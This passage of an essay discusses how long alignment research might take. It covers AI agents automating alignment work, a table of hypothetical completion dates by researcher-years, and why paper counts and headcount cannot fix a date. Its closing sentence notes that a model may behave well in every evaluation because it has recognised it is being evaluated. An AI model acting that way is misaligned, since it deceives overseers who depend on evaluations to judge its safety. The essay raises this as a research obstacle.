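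AI agents have done well on alignment failures that a computer can score and poorly at choosing between research proposals. A small field is therefore most likely to be enough if the remaining problems can also be scored by computer, but nobody has measured how many can. At the February summit, attendees disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or only a hope.

### Why no date follows

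A completion date can't be estimated from headcount alone, because it also depends on how much work the problem requires. The table shows when a field of 600 people, growing by 26% a year from 2025, would finish three hypothetical amounts of work.

| Work required | Finished around |
|---|---|
| 5,000 researcher-years | 2030 |
| 50,000 researcher-years | 2038 |
| 500,000 researcher-years | 2048 |

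Nobody knows the amount of work required to within a factor of ten, and a tenfold error moves the date by eight to ten years. Other scientific and technical achievements do not narrow the range much, since the Apollo program involved about 400,000 people and Isaac Newton worked out the law of universal gravitation largely alone.

Researcher-years also don't simply add up, because some work has to wait for other work. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time needed to build the atomic bomb. Similarly, safety researchers can prepare for failures that appear only in more capable models, but they cannot test a remedy on those models until the models exist, and each new generation may fail in new ways.

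Paper counts are an even worse basis for a date. Researchers wrote thousands of papers on adversarial examples without securing classifiers of small images. A paper that proposes a defence and a paper that breaks it each add one to the count, though together they may make no progress on the problem. Researchers also have no agreed test for when the larger problem is solved, since a model that behaves well in every evaluation may have recognised that it was being evaluated.
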